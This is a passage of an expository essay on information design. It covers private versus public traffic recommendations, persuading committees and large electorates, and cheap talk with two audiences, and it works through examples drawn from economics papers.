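Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2017), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, give a similar example, in which the reliable road gets congested but the uncertain one never does. Every public signal leaves the average cost at 0.5, while private recommendations reduce it to 17/36 (about 0.472), again the best possible. One obedience constraint holds only narrowly, because a driver who is advised to take the uncertain road expects it to cost 0.455, against 0.485 for the other road.

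### When drivers compare messages

The scheme fails if the drivers pool their messages. The adviser sends "A" only on clear days, so if any driver receives an "A", they all learn that the road is clear. Everyone then takes A, the cost returns to 1, and the gain disappears. A cleverer rule would not help, because drivers who have seen all the same messages share the same beliefs, just as they would if the adviser sent public signals.

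Sharing on a small scale does much less damage. If each driver checks two phones that receive independent recommendations, 75% of drivers see at least one "A" on a clear day, and the average cost over all days rises from 0.875 to 0.906. The adviser can compensate by sending "A" to only about 29% of phones, so that half the drivers see one. More simply, Das and colleagues suggest using GPS to identify phones in the same car and sending them the same message. The adviser can treat a car, a family or a small group of friends as one driver, but not a group that makes up most of the traffic.

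It is less clear whether drivers would share on that scale. A driver who hears "A" loses nothing by telling one friend, but if the news reaches everyone, that driver's trip takes twice as long. The drivers who heard "B" most want to pool messages, but they have nothing to reveal. A service that collected messages automatically would avoid this problem, as would a rival app that reported the road conditions. Das and colleagues point out that each driver would gain by switching to such a rival, although all drivers would lose if everyone switched.

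Drivers could also try to act together without sharing what they have heard. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, allow a group of recipients to deviate jointly whenever every member expects to gain, and assume that they don't communicate further. In the two-road scheme, no joint deviation meets this condition, whatever the size of the group. If drivers who heard "B" moved to road A together, they would only make it more crowded, and no driver who heard "A" would switch from a cost of 0.5 to a cost of 1.

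In other games, joint deviations do restrict the adviser. In Shaki and colleagues' example, two recipients earn 1 each if both take the recommended action. If one instead takes a second action and the other a third, one earns 10 and the other 0, and the state determines which of them gets the 10. The two states are equally likely, so if the adviser gives only its recommendation, each recipient expects 5 from deviating together and both abandon the advice. If the adviser also reveals the state, the one who would get 0 refuses to deviate. The adviser therefore has to disclose the state even though it has no bearing on the recommended action. More generally, the adviser must add to its recommendations whatever information would make some member of each possible coalition refuse. Shaki and colleagues show that the best rule can be computed efficiently if there is a fixed limit on the number of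 recipients who can deviate together, and that the problem is NP-hard without one.

They compare public and private channels with a semi-private one, in which everyone sees what the adviser recommends to everyone else, but the adviser can also send each recipient private information about the state. In the two-road example, this is no better than a public signal. Suppose everyone sees that the adviser is sending a share x of drivers to road A, and that this leaves an accident probability of m. Drivers who hear "B" will obey only if x + 2m is at least 1, and drivers who hear "A" only if it is at most 1. Private messages don't change this, because each driver's beliefs must still average out to m. If the adviser sends drivers to both roads, x + 2m must therefore equal 1, so every driver's expected cost is 1. The expected cost is also 1 if the adviser sends everyone to the same road. In this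 example, an app that shows its users how many drivers it is sending down each road loses the whole advantage of private recommendations.

### How much private recommendations can achieve

The two-road example is unusually favourable. Das and colleagues also study a network with two outer routes, each with one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and one that slows down with traffic. A bridge that takes no time to cross lets drivers use both congestible stretches and avoid both fixed ones. Each driver is tempted to cross it, although they would all do better if nobody did. This is known as Braess's paradox. The state determines how strongly traffic slows the congestible stretches, by a factor of either 1 or 1.75.

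The average cost is 2 under no information, full disclosure or any other public signal, and would be 1.6875 if nobody used the bridge. The best private recommendations lower it to 1.905, closing about 30% of the gap. In the milder state, where informed drivers would all cross the bridge, the adviser persuades 34% to stay off it. To make this advice worth following, the adviser has to send 23% of drivers over the bridge in the worse state, where only 14% of informed drivers would cross. On some days, some drivers do worse than they would under full disclosure.

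There is also a general limit on how much signals can improve on full disclosure. Nachbar and Xu (2020) show in *The Power of Signaling* that total travel time under full disclosure, divided by total travel time under the best signalling rule, can never exceed the price of anarchy. The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time when everyone acts selfishly to the lowest possible total, taken in the state where that ratio is highest. When travel times rise linearly with traffic, it is at most 4/3, so no adviser can save drivers more than a quarter of their travel time compared with full disclosure. The two-road scheme saves an eighth. The limit can be higher when travel times rise in other ways, and Nachbar and Xu find no limit on the ratio when they compare the best signalling rule with giving no information.

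An adviser reaches the best traffic pattern only if drivers are uncertain enough. Suppose accidents happen with probability q and the adviser sends a share x of drivers to road A on clear days. A driver told to take B would save 1 − x by disobeying on a clear day and lose 1 by disobeying after an accident. Drivers obey if (1 − q) × (1 − x)² ≤ q. When x is one half, q must be at least 20%. If accidents are rarer, too many drivers told to take B would take A in the hope that it was clear, so the adviser has to send more than half of drivers to A on clear days.

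*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives the exact condition under which private recommendations achieve the best traffic pattern, for a class of networks where travel times rise linearly with traffic and the best pattern uses every route in every state. The two-road example falls outside this class because nobody should take A after an accident. Suppose there are two roads, and the travel time on each is its empty-road time plus the share of drivers on it. Let Δ be the difference between the roads' average empty-road times. Private recommendations achieve the best pattern exactly when the variance of the difference in empty-road times is at least Δ(2 − Δ). In the paper's example, one empty road takes 2 and the other takes 1.8 plus or minus some amount, with equal chances. Here Δ is 0.2, so the variance must be at least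 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36, and the amount must be at least 0.6. If the two roads have the same average empty-road time, private recommendations always achieve the best pattern.

With three roads, equal averages are not enough to ensure that drivers follow recommendations. Suppose one source of delay, such as rain, slows the first road, slows the second between one and two times as much, and does not affect the third. The best pattern then sends more drivers to the first road in dry weather than in rain. A driver told to take the first road therefore infers that the weather is probably dry, which favors the second road even more, and takes the second road instead.

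### Drivers with different beliefs

So far every driver has known how common accidents are. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) examines what happens when drivers interpret recommendations using beliefs that differ from the adviser's. It requires every driver to be willing to follow the recommendation under any belief within a certain distance of the adviser's. The largest distance at which a recommendation rule meets this requirement is called its robustness radius.

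The two-road scheme has a fairly large one. A driver who hears "A" will obey whatever they thought beforehand, provided they trust the rule, and a driver who hears "B" will obey as long as they think accidents happen on at least 20% of days. The true figure is 50%, so drivers can underestimate it by 30 percentage points. To accommodate more optimistic drivers, the adviser has to send more people to A on clear days:

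| Lowest accident probability any driver believes in | Share sent to A on clear days | Average cost when accidents happen half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 50% | 0.875 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.889 |
| 2% | 86% | 0.939 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 |

This matches Hu and Ferguson's general result that the adviser's lowest achievable cost never falls, and may rise, as it demands more robustness. They also show that recommending the traffic pattern drivers would choose if they knew the state works for any beliefs. In the two-road example, this rule is full disclosure, which gains nothing. If the adviser cannot recommend those patterns, perhaps because it must keep traffic off a certain street, there may be no rule that works when beliefs differ even slightly.

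### Do people follow the recommendations?

*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) reports the closest test, a laboratory experiment adapted from Das and colleagues' model. Participants in groups of five, reshuffled every round, chose between two boxes. Box A paid 30 points in the good state and 10 in the bad state, and the two states were equally likely. Box B paid 30 − 5X points, where X was the number of people who chose it, so it represented the congested road. The group does best if nobody chooses B in the good state and two people choose it in the bad state. In the information treatment, each participant received a private recommendation. All five received "Choose A" in the good state, while in the bad state two received "Choose B" and three received "Choose A".

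Participants followed 75% of the recommendations. In the bad state, however, the average number of people choosing B rose from 1.73 to 2.49, above the target of two, and the group's earnings fell. A second treatment replaced the recommendations with a 5-point charge for choosing B, and the average fell from 2 to 1.38. In the good state, both treatments reduced the share of people choosing B from about 38% to about 26%.

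Lu attributes the failure to gambling. About 27% of those with partial information, the people who received "Choose A", went to B anyway, hoping that the state was bad and that the others would leave B uncrowded. Lu describes them as exploiting their information and not as confused, but the payoffs do not support this. If everyone else obeyed, choosing B after hearing "Choose A" would earn 21.25 points on average, compared with 22.5 for obeying. Once a quarter of the others gamble too, it earns only about 17. The obedience constraint held, but by so little that a participant might not have noticed. (One passage of the paper has participants seeing the state before they choose, which would make the recommendations pointless, but the description of the experimental procedure has them learning it afterwards.)

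A little disobedience has the same effect on the two roads. If 10% of the drivers who hear "B" take A anyway, the average cost rises from 0.875 to 0.931. At 20%, the recommendations no longer reduce the average cost at all. At Lu's rate of 27%, the cost is 1.056, so drivers would be better off without an adviser.

Earlier experiments suggest that people may hesitate to follow recommendations because they doubt that others will follow theirs. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, gave players private recommendations in a hawk-dove game, where each player wants to be aggressive if the other backs down. Players were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations, but followed them when their opponents were robots that always obeyed. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern for the opponent's payoff does not explain the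 difference. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, studied the similar game of Chicken and found that players with private recommendations behaved differently both from players without them and from the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium.

These were abstract games played for points or money, with no actual driving. Real drivers might comply more, out of habit or because checking the alternative takes effort. They also rarely know the rule behind their recommendations, although all of these models assume they do. Private recommendations seem more reliable when disobeying would clearly make a driver's trip worse than when it would make little or no difference.

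### The same adviser with another goal

The two-road adviser withholds information for the drivers' own benefit. An adviser working for residents who wanted no traffic on road A would say nothing, and everyone would take B. An adviser working for a shop on road A would do best with full disclosure, which puts an average of half the drivers on A. To send drivers to A on accident days as well, it would have to make A less crowded on clear days, and it would lose more customers on clear days than it gained on accident days. Both advisers leave the drivers with a cost of 1 instead of 0.875.

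An adviser that wanted revenue could achieve the lowest total cost while choosing who benefits. Suppose half of drivers pay for a subscription. The adviser sends them "A" on clear days and "B" on other days, and always sends "B" to everyone else. Subscribers' average cost is 0.75, and other drivers' is 1. The other drivers have no reason to take road A instead, because its average cost to them would be ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.25. Ambrogio and colleagues rule this out by requiring every driver on the same trip to have the same chance of each message.

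Whatever its goal, an adviser cannot raise the average cost above 1 if the drivers understand its rule and respond correctly, because road B costs 1 no matter what other drivers do. The two firms in the earlier example had no such safe option, since each lost money when the other invested. Drivers don't always have a safe option either. Das and colleagues cite a result by Acemoglu and coauthors that telling some drivers about an additional route can leave those drivers worse off.

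The effect of an adviser's signals also depends on how many drivers receive them. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) models an authority that tries to bring about its preferred traffic pattern with signals that reach only some travellers. In the two-road example, accurate reports are more useful when their reach is limited. If a quarter of drivers receive an accurate report and the rest know nothing, the average cost is 0.906. If half receive it, the average cost is 0.875, the lowest possible, so the adviser has no need to withhold information from the drivers it reaches. Each additional recipient beyond half reduces the report's benefit to the group, and the benefit is zero when everyone receives it. A navigation system, or any AI provider that guides a whole population, can therefore help its users only by telling some of them less than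 others.

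## Voters who receive advice before a ballot

Unlike a driver's choice of road, which always affects traffic, a voter's choice rarely affects the result, because it matters only when the other votes are so evenly split that hers is decisive. An adviser that briefs voters separately has some control over when that happens. Private messages can therefore give the adviser either much more influence than a public message or less, depending on how the voters reason.

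Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, give the example of a committee of three that decides by majority whether to ban cars on certain days. The ban is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise. The members want a good ban to pass and a bad one to fail, and they consider both mistakes equally serious, so each member favours the ban when it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The adviser wants the ban to pass either way and commits to a signalling rule.

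Without advice the ban never passes, and under full disclosure it passes 30% of the time. With a public signal, the members share beliefs and aims, so they behave like a single voter. The adviser always announces "yes" in the good state and does so with probability b in the bad one. The members vote yes after that announcement if 0.3 ≥ 0.7 × b, so b can be at most 3/7. At that value, the ban passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, the same rate the prosecutor reached with a single judge and the same prior.

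### Two votes instead of three

When the ban is bad, the public signal produces either three yes votes or none, although two would be enough. Private messages let the adviser seek only two votes in that case. When the ban is good, the adviser tells all three members "yes". When it is bad, with probability r the adviser tells two randomly chosen members "yes" and the third "no". Otherwise, it tells all three "no".

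A given member then hears "yes" in the bad state with probability 2r/3. If she judges by her own message alone, she votes yes as long as 0.3 ≥ 0.7 × 2r/3, so r can go up to 9/14. At r = 9/14, the ban passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75% of the time.

No other rule does better with members who vote this way. A "yes" convinces a member only if they hear it at least as often when the ban is good as when it is bad. Good bans can produce at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 yes votes per ballot on average, so bad bans can't produce more than 0.9 either. A bad ban needs two yes votes to pass, so bad bans can pass on at most 45% of ballots.

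The members reach the right decision only 55% of the time under this rule, compared with 70% if they had no adviser and always voted no. (The public signal leaves them at 70%.)

The gain from private messages depends on the adviser coordinating them. Kerman and colleagues calculate that if each member independently heard "yes" with probability 3/7 in the bad state, the ban would pass about 58% of the time, slightly less often than with a public signal. Wang's *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (2015) also finds, in another committee model, that the adviser never gains from persuading members privately rather than publicly.

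*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) recounts that Arieli and Babichenko (2019) characterised the best private rules for two states and a fixed quota of votes. They assume that one recipient's action does not affect another's payoff, so a voter has no reason to think about how the others will vote. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, defend a similar assumption for ordinary elections. A voter knows that she has practically no chance of deciding the result, so they assume that she votes for the satisfaction of backing the right side. They add that most studies find some strategic voting, but that the large majority of voters are usually not strategic.

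### What a voter learns from being decisive

A committee of three is different because a member can easily work out when her vote will count. Suppose she hears "yes" under the 75% rule and expects the other two to follow their messages. If the ban is good, both of them also heard "yes", and it passes whatever she does. If it is bad, exactly one of them heard "yes", and her vote decides. Voting no therefore stops a bad ban without blocking a good one. Since she considers the two states equally likely after hearing "yes", voting no raises her chance of getting the right result from 50% to 100%.

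This is an example of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer called the swing voter's curse. A voter with partial information casts the deciding vote only when she should vote against the side she believes in.

The 75% rule therefore fails with strategic voters, meaning voters who consider when their vote matters. If they still receive messages under the rule, there are several possible equilibria. In one, two members follow their messages and the third always votes no, so the ban passes 45% of the time. In another, each member who hears "yes" tosses a coin to decide how to vote, and the ban passes 26% of the time, which is less than under full disclosure.

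The committee members could also defeat the rule by sharing their messages. Unlike the drivers, they all want the same result and have no reason to hide what they were told. Under the 75% rule, a single "no" means that the ban is bad. If all three members compare messages, they know for certain whether the ban is good, and it passes 30% of the time. If only two compare messages, it passes 45% of the time.

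The adviser can redesign its rule so that following the messages is an equilibrium. Kerman and colleagues require both that members vote according to their own beliefs and that none of them could gain by voting differently. With three members, the adviser can then achieve at most 60% again. It can do so with the public signal, under which all three vote the same way and no vote is decisive. It can also do so by sending "yes" to exactly two members in the good state and in 3/7 of bad states. With the second method, a member who hears "yes" is decisive in both states, so she learns nothing new from being decisive.

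In larger committees, the adviser can still gain from private messages. If passing the proposal takes k votes, the adviser's best rule under Kerman and colleagues' requirement is to send "yes" to k + 1 voters in the bad state instead of k, so that no single voter is decisive. With n voters and a prior of 0.3, the proposal then passes with probability 0.3 × (n + k + 1)/(k + 1), compared with 0.3 × (n + k)/k if voters judge only by their own message.

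| Voters | Votes needed | Public signal | Private, voters judge by own message | Private, obeying is also an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 11 | 6 | 60% | 85% | 77% |
| 101 | 51 | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| Very many | Just over half | 60% | 90% | 90% |

One extra vote reduces the adviser's influence a lot in a committee of five but hardly at all in an electorate of thousands. At 90%, the voters make the right decision only 40% of the time.

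### Votes that never decide anything

An equilibrium that depends on no vote being decisive is suspect. Suppose the adviser tells the three members nothing and they all vote yes. No member can change the result alone, so none gains by voting no, and the ban always passes. This would be an equilibrium even if everyone knew that the ban was bad. Obedience constraints don't rule it out, because they only cover one voter disobeying at a time. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, confirm that this is the best equilibrium for the adviser, but they call it "unappealing" and therefore require voters to follow their own beliefs. As Bergemann and Morris point out, the standard analysis lets the adviser pick the equilibrium. That assumption was already generous to the adviser with two firms, and with voters it makes the adviser's signals unnecessary.

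A simple test is to suppose that every voter makes a mistake 1% of the time, so any vote could be decisive. If all three members vote yes without information, a member who imagines being decisive still thinks the ban is good with probability 0.3, so she switches to no. The public signal passes the test because, after a public "yes", a member is equally likely to be decisive whether the ban is good or bad, so imagining that she is decisive doesn't change the belief she formed from the signal.

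The rule with a safety margin fails. In a committee of five, all five hear "yes" in the good state, so a member's vote is decisive only if two of the other four make mistakes. In the bad state only four hear "yes", and one mistake is enough. A member who hears "yes" is about 50 times as likely to be decisive in the bad state as in the good one, so she should vote no. The adviser can repair the rule by adding a few good cases in which exactly three members hear "yes" and a few bad cases in which exactly two do, so that each message is right in the cases where the member's vote is most likely to be decisive.

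Unfortunately, the same repair can bring back an equilibrium almost as bad as the one in which everyone votes yes without information. Consider this rule for the committee of three:

| Who hears "yes" | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | 90% | 98% |
| Exactly two members | 10% | 0% |
| Nobody | 0% | 2% |

If everyone obeys, the ban passes 98.6% of the time. A member who hears "yes" sees only a 30% chance that the ban is good, so she believes it should fail. But her vote is decisive only when exactly two members hear "yes", which happens only when the ban is good. She therefore strictly prefers to vote yes, and still does if everyone makes mistakes 1% of the time. The adviser now benefits from the same reasoning that protected the committee from the 75% rule.

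Voters' beliefs must still average out to the prior, as the single firm's did, but voters act instead on what they would believe if their vote were decisive. The adviser can choose that belief almost freely by deciding what advice to give in a few rare cases.

The members could easily avoid being steered. If they compared messages, the ban would pass only when exactly two had heard "yes", which happens 3% of the time. If two of them agreed to vote no, the ban would always fail and the committee would be right 70% of the time instead of 31%. The rule therefore fails Shaki and colleagues' test of joint deviations, even if only two members can act together. The public signal that passes the ban 60% of the time meets the test, and members who receive it have nothing to learn from each other. For a small committee that meets before it votes, 60% seems a more realistic limit than 75% or 98.6%.

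A voter might also care how she voted, whether or not her vote was decisive. In Shaki and colleagues' example of a drug-approval committee, junior members gain 2 if the committee approves an unsafe drug that they voted against, while senior members lose 2 in the same case because they care more about the agency's reputation. Under the example's payoffs, both kinds of member need to be 75% sure that the drug is safe to vote for approval if their own vote is decisive. If the committee will approve the drug anyway, a junior member needs to be only 62.5% sure and a senior member only 33%. A company that wanted the senior members' votes would therefore try to convince them that approval was certain.

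*Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that a voter suffers a personal loss if she votes for the adviser's preferred action. A voter whose vote could never be decisive would then vote no to avoid the loss, which rules out the equilibrium in which everyone votes yes only because no single vote matters. The size of the loss differs between voters, and the adviser uses private messages to get those with smaller losses to support the action more often than the others when it is the wrong choice. The action passes more often than it would with only public messages, but it can't pass with certainty unless at least one voter would have chosen it without persuasion if she were deciding alone. An earlier version, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), explains that the adviser uses the private messages to assemble several different winning coalitions.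 A voter who belongs to more than one can't tell from her own message which one she is in.

### Committees whose members disagree

When voters are identical, the adviser needs private messages to win with different majorities on different occasions. When voters want different things, a public signal can also do this. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely states. In each state, the proposal gives a different voter a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Without information, every voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If the adviser fully discloses the state, the two voters who would lose vote no.

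The adviser can get the proposal passed every time by publicly naming one of the two losers. Each of the other two voters then has an even chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so they outvote the named loser. Every voter loses 0.3 on average, even though each understood the announcement and voted in her own interest.

Alonso and Câmara assume that each voter backs whichever option she prefers given her beliefs, which rules out equilibria in which people vote yes only because their votes don't matter. They also point out that a voter learns nothing from being decisive in their model, since everyone has seen the same evidence. Their general result is that if a proposal needs k votes to pass, and k is less than the number of voters, the adviser's best public signal makes at most k − 1 voters strictly better off than they would be with no signal. Under simple majority rule, the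 adviser therefore never makes a majority better off, and it can make a majority worse off even if all the voters would have agreed had they known the state.

Under unanimity, by contrast, no voter is worse off with the adviser's signal than without one. In the three-state example, the voters' gains and losses sum to −0.9 in every state, so at least one voter always expects to lose and the proposal never passes. A stricter voting rule makes it easier to block good proposals, but it also forces the adviser to provide better evidence. Alonso and Câmara show that if voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full information, all of them weakly prefer unanimity to any other rule. Voters might do better still by keeping simple majority and promising to reject any proposal that comes without full disclosure. But they could not keep that promise if the adviser offered very good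 but incomplete evidence, because a majority would want to accept.

Unanimity also protects the committee considering the car ban. The ban now needs all three votes, so the adviser can't pass it by persuading only some of the members, and Kerman and colleagues show that private messages are no better than a public signal. A member who hears "yes" under the best rule can safely follow it, because her vote is decisive in both the good state and the bad one. If one member wanted to be 60% sure instead of 50%, the ban would pass 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the time, so the most sceptical member determines how often the adviser can get the ban passed. Bardhi and Guo (2018) studied persuasion under unanimity in more detail, assuming that everyone knows the voters' preferences.

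Private persuasion may also be easier to design. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* reports a proof that an algorithm can efficiently find a private rule when a proposal needs a fixed number of votes, whereas even approximating the best public rule is NP-hard. This difficulty doesn't arise in the car ban example because its voters are identical and there are only two states.

### Large elections

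So far, the adviser has been able to use a rule that fits its voters closely. Heese and Lauermann (2021), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study a large majority election in which it can't. Voters have different, private preferences, and some back the same side whatever the state. Each voter also has some evidence of her own. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) had shown that, under fairly broad conditions, such an election produces the same result as if everyone knew the state. Heese and Lauermann prove that an adviser can nonetheless bring about any result it likes in each state, with probability close to one, in some equilibrium. It could even get the electorate to choose, in every state, the opposite of what a fully informed majority would want.

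The method is easiest to follow when the adviser is the voters' only source of information. Call the two states α and β. Almost always, the adviser tells every voter the truth, sending message a in state α and b in state β. Occasionally, it sends almost everyone an uninformative message z and the few others the wrong message, which is a in state β and b in state α.

A strategic voter who hears the message a asks what a tied election would imply. When the adviser tells everyone the truth, all voters hold the same message and one side wins by a wide margin. When most voters hear z, the election is closer. A tie therefore suggests that the adviser is sending its rare misleading messages, in which case a means β. Voters who reason this way vote as if each message meant its opposite. Since the adviser nearly always tells the truth, the wrong side nearly always wins.

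This inference becomes very strong as the electorate grows. Suppose one side would win 60% of the vote when the adviser tells the truth and 52% when it sends mostly z. With 1,001 voters, Heese and Lauermann's formula makes a tie about 330 million times as likely in the second case. That outweighs the second case's rarity, even if it occurs in only one election in a hundred. With 101 voters, a tie is only seven times as likely. But Heese and Lauermann give an example, with different numbers, in which the method works with as few as 15 voters.

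The adviser needs to know very little about the electorate, because the same signalling rule works for a wide range of priors and preferences, even when voters have evidence of their own. The adviser also needs almost no commitment. In *Persuasion in Elections when Voting is Costly* (2024), Heese and Lauermann extend the result to elections in which voting is costly, provided that voters' own evidence is imprecise enough or few voters are partisans. They conclude that an outside observer who can't rule out this kind of additional information can't rule out any election result.

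When the adviser is the only source of information, its rule also has an equilibrium that gives the fully informed result. Heese and Lauermann give two reasons to expect the manipulated equilibrium instead. First, voters who start with almost any pattern of behaviour and repeatedly adjust to what the others are doing end up close to it. Second, the manipulated equilibrium requires only simple reasoning, because a voter interprets her message as if it were one of the misleading ones, while any other equilibrium requires her to calculate the chances of a tie in detail.

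But Heese and Lauermann's messages work only on voters who think about ties, and if Gradwohl and colleagues are right, most voters in a national election don't. Voters who took the messages at face value would nearly always believe the truth and vote accordingly, so an adviser that wrongly expected them to think about ties would end up informing them. The 75% rule, by contrast, works on voters who take their messages at face value and fails with those who ask when their vote will count. To manipulate an election with private messages, an adviser therefore needs to know how its voters reason, even if it doesn't need to know what they want.

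## An adviser bound by no rule who speaks to two audiences

Every adviser so far had to follow a signalling rule that its recipients knew. Without that commitment, the single firm's adviser loses all its influence, because it would say "invest" whatever the state. Promising to be more careful would not help, because nothing would bind the adviser to its promise.

Cheap talk can still carry information when the adviser and the recipient want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows a number that the recipient wants to know, and showed that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in.

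Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A factory wants its output to equal demand, while its adviser wants output to be 0.1 higher. Exact reports can't be credible, because the adviser would add 0.1 to any figure the factory was going to believe. But the adviser can credibly say "low" when demand is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The factory then produces 0.15 or 0.65. When demand is exactly 0.3, the adviser's ideal output is 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the adviser has no reason to misreport on either side of 0.3.

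| Extra output the adviser wants | Most intervals it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) |

With two intervals, the factory's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero under full disclosure. The adviser's inability to commit hurts both sides. Like the lobbyist with the politician, the adviser can't shift the factory's average output, so it would commit to full disclosure if it could. Crawford and Sobel show that the recipient does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided that they play the most detailed equilibrium. But in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), where the sender wants to inform as well as persuade, even a slight desire to persuade can destroy much of the information.

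Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that an adviser loses nothing by being unable to commit exactly when some rule without randomness is optimal for an adviser who can commit. The result assumes finitely many states and actions and excludes knife-edge cases. Suppose that such a rule is optimal but the adviser would still like to switch its message in some state. A recipient who strictly prefers its current action would respond to each message in the same way even if there were a small chance of that switch, so the adviser could have gained by writing that chance into the rule. The single firm's adviser does benefit from commitment, because its best rule recommends investment at random in half of bad states. The result does not cover the factory, because the factory adjusts its output slightly after any change in the rule. When the recipient has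 two actions, commitment has no value for at least a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences.

### Adding a second audience

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked how a second audience affects what an adviser bound by no rule can credibly say. The adviser knows which of two states is true. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the state, regardless of what the other audience does. The adviser's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience's action.

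For each audience and state, we can calculate how much the adviser gains if that audience takes the right action instead of the wrong one. Honest private advice to an audience is an equilibrium if the adviser's gain from that audience is not negative in either state. In public, the adviser has to tell both audiences the same thing, so only the sum of the two gains in each state matters.

Suppose the adviser gains 1 whenever the firm invests. Compared with a wrong decision, a correct decision by the firm is then worth 1 to the adviser in the good state and −1 in the bad state. The other audience, an insurer, pays the adviser 2 whenever the advice leads it to set the right premium.

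| Adviser's gain from a correct action | Good state | Bad state | Can advice be honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, in private | 1 | −1 | No |
| Insurer, in private | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both, in public | 3 | 1 | Yes |

A second audience can protect a recipient better than an adviser's commitment to a rule does. Here the insurer makes the adviser credible to the firm, because if the adviser told both that a bad state was good, it would gain 1 from the firm's investment but lose 2 from the insurer. The firm therefore learns the state and earns 0.25 on average, whereas an adviser who could commit to a rule would choose one that leaves the firm with 0.

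If the adviser instead gains 3 when the firm invests, the effect runs the other way.

| Adviser's gain from a correct action | Good state | Bad state | Can advice be honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, in private | 3 | −3 | No |
| Insurer, in private | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both, in public | 5 | −1 | No |

The insurer could have trusted a private report, but it can't trust a public one. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they call the first effect one-sided discipline. Their example is a company that would honestly tell investors about its prospects but would always try to scare off a potential competitor. Whether its public statements are credible depends on which audience matters more to it.

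Subversion can still leave some information in the adviser's messages. Farrell and Gibbons consider only equilibria without randomness, but suppose that the adviser says "good" in half of bad states and the firm invests two thirds of the time when it hears "good". In the bad state, the adviser then earns an average of 3 × ⅔ = 2 from the firm if it says "good" and 2 from the insurer if it says "bad", so it is indifferent between the two messages. The firm is indifferent about investing when it hears "good", because the chance of the good state is then two thirds. As long as that chance is high enough for the insurer to act on, this is an equilibrium in which both audiences learn something.

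An adviser who would lie to each audience in private may be honest with both in public. Consider a company that deals with a credit-rating agency and a trade union. A high rating is worth 3 to the company when it is strong and 1 when it is weak, while modest wage demands are worth 1 when it is strong and 3 when it is weak. In private it always tells the agency that it is strong and the union that it is weak, so neither believes it. In public both hear the same claim, so the company can get only one of the two benefits. Whether it is strong or weak, it gets 3 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

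In their two-state model, an adviser with no reason to lie to either audience separately has no reason to lie to them together. With three possible states, however, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds cases in which advice is credible in private but not in public. These cases presumably involve advice that reveals only part of the truth, since the two-state argument still applies when the adviser tells each audience everything.

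*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, reports laboratory games in which senders passed on more information when an honest equilibrium existed than when only an uninformative one did. Adding a second audience also changed what senders told the first.

### When the adviser would rather say nothing

An adviser who can speak credibly may still prefer to say nothing. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a manager knows which of two employees will be promoted, and the other would do better to leave. Suppose keeping the employee who will be promoted is worth 2 to the manager and keeping the other is worth 1. At a joint meeting, the manager can credibly name who will be promoted, because lying would keep the less valuable employee and lose the more valuable one. But if both employees would stay for an even chance of promotion, saying nothing keeps them both and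 is worth 3. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a manager to avoid speaking in public, though the manager might still make meaningless statements to each employee in private.

The manager's silence works because, without information, each employee acts as if she were the one getting promoted. If both audiences would, without information, act as if the same state were true, the adviser could produce those actions by naming that state, so being able to speak credibly can't hurt it. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the adviser. Farrell and Gibbons think it is unlikely to last when an honest equilibrium is available, because the adviser could point out that it gains from being believed only if its claim is true.

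They assume throughout that each audience cares only about its own action. Two competing firms would violate this assumption, and honest public advice could leave both worse off, as in the earlier example of firms that damage each other.

### An adviser that usually keeps to its rule

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) covers the cases between full commitment and none. The adviser announces a rule, which determines its message with probability x. Otherwise, the adviser sees the state and sends whatever message it likes. The recipient knows x but can't tell whether the rule determined the message.

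When the single firm's adviser is free to ignore its rule, it always says "invest". The firm will follow that advice only if it hears it in at most half of bad states. With x = 0.8, the adviser is free 20% of the time, so it can announce a rule that recommends investment in 37.5% of bad states and still stay within the limit (0.8 × 37.5% + 20% = 50%). The firm then invests 75% of the time, exactly as it would with full commitment. With x = 0.5, the announced rule has to be completely honest, but the firm still invests 75% of the time. The adviser therefore has the same influence at any x from 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm would hear "invest" in more than half of bad states even under an honest rule, so it never invests.

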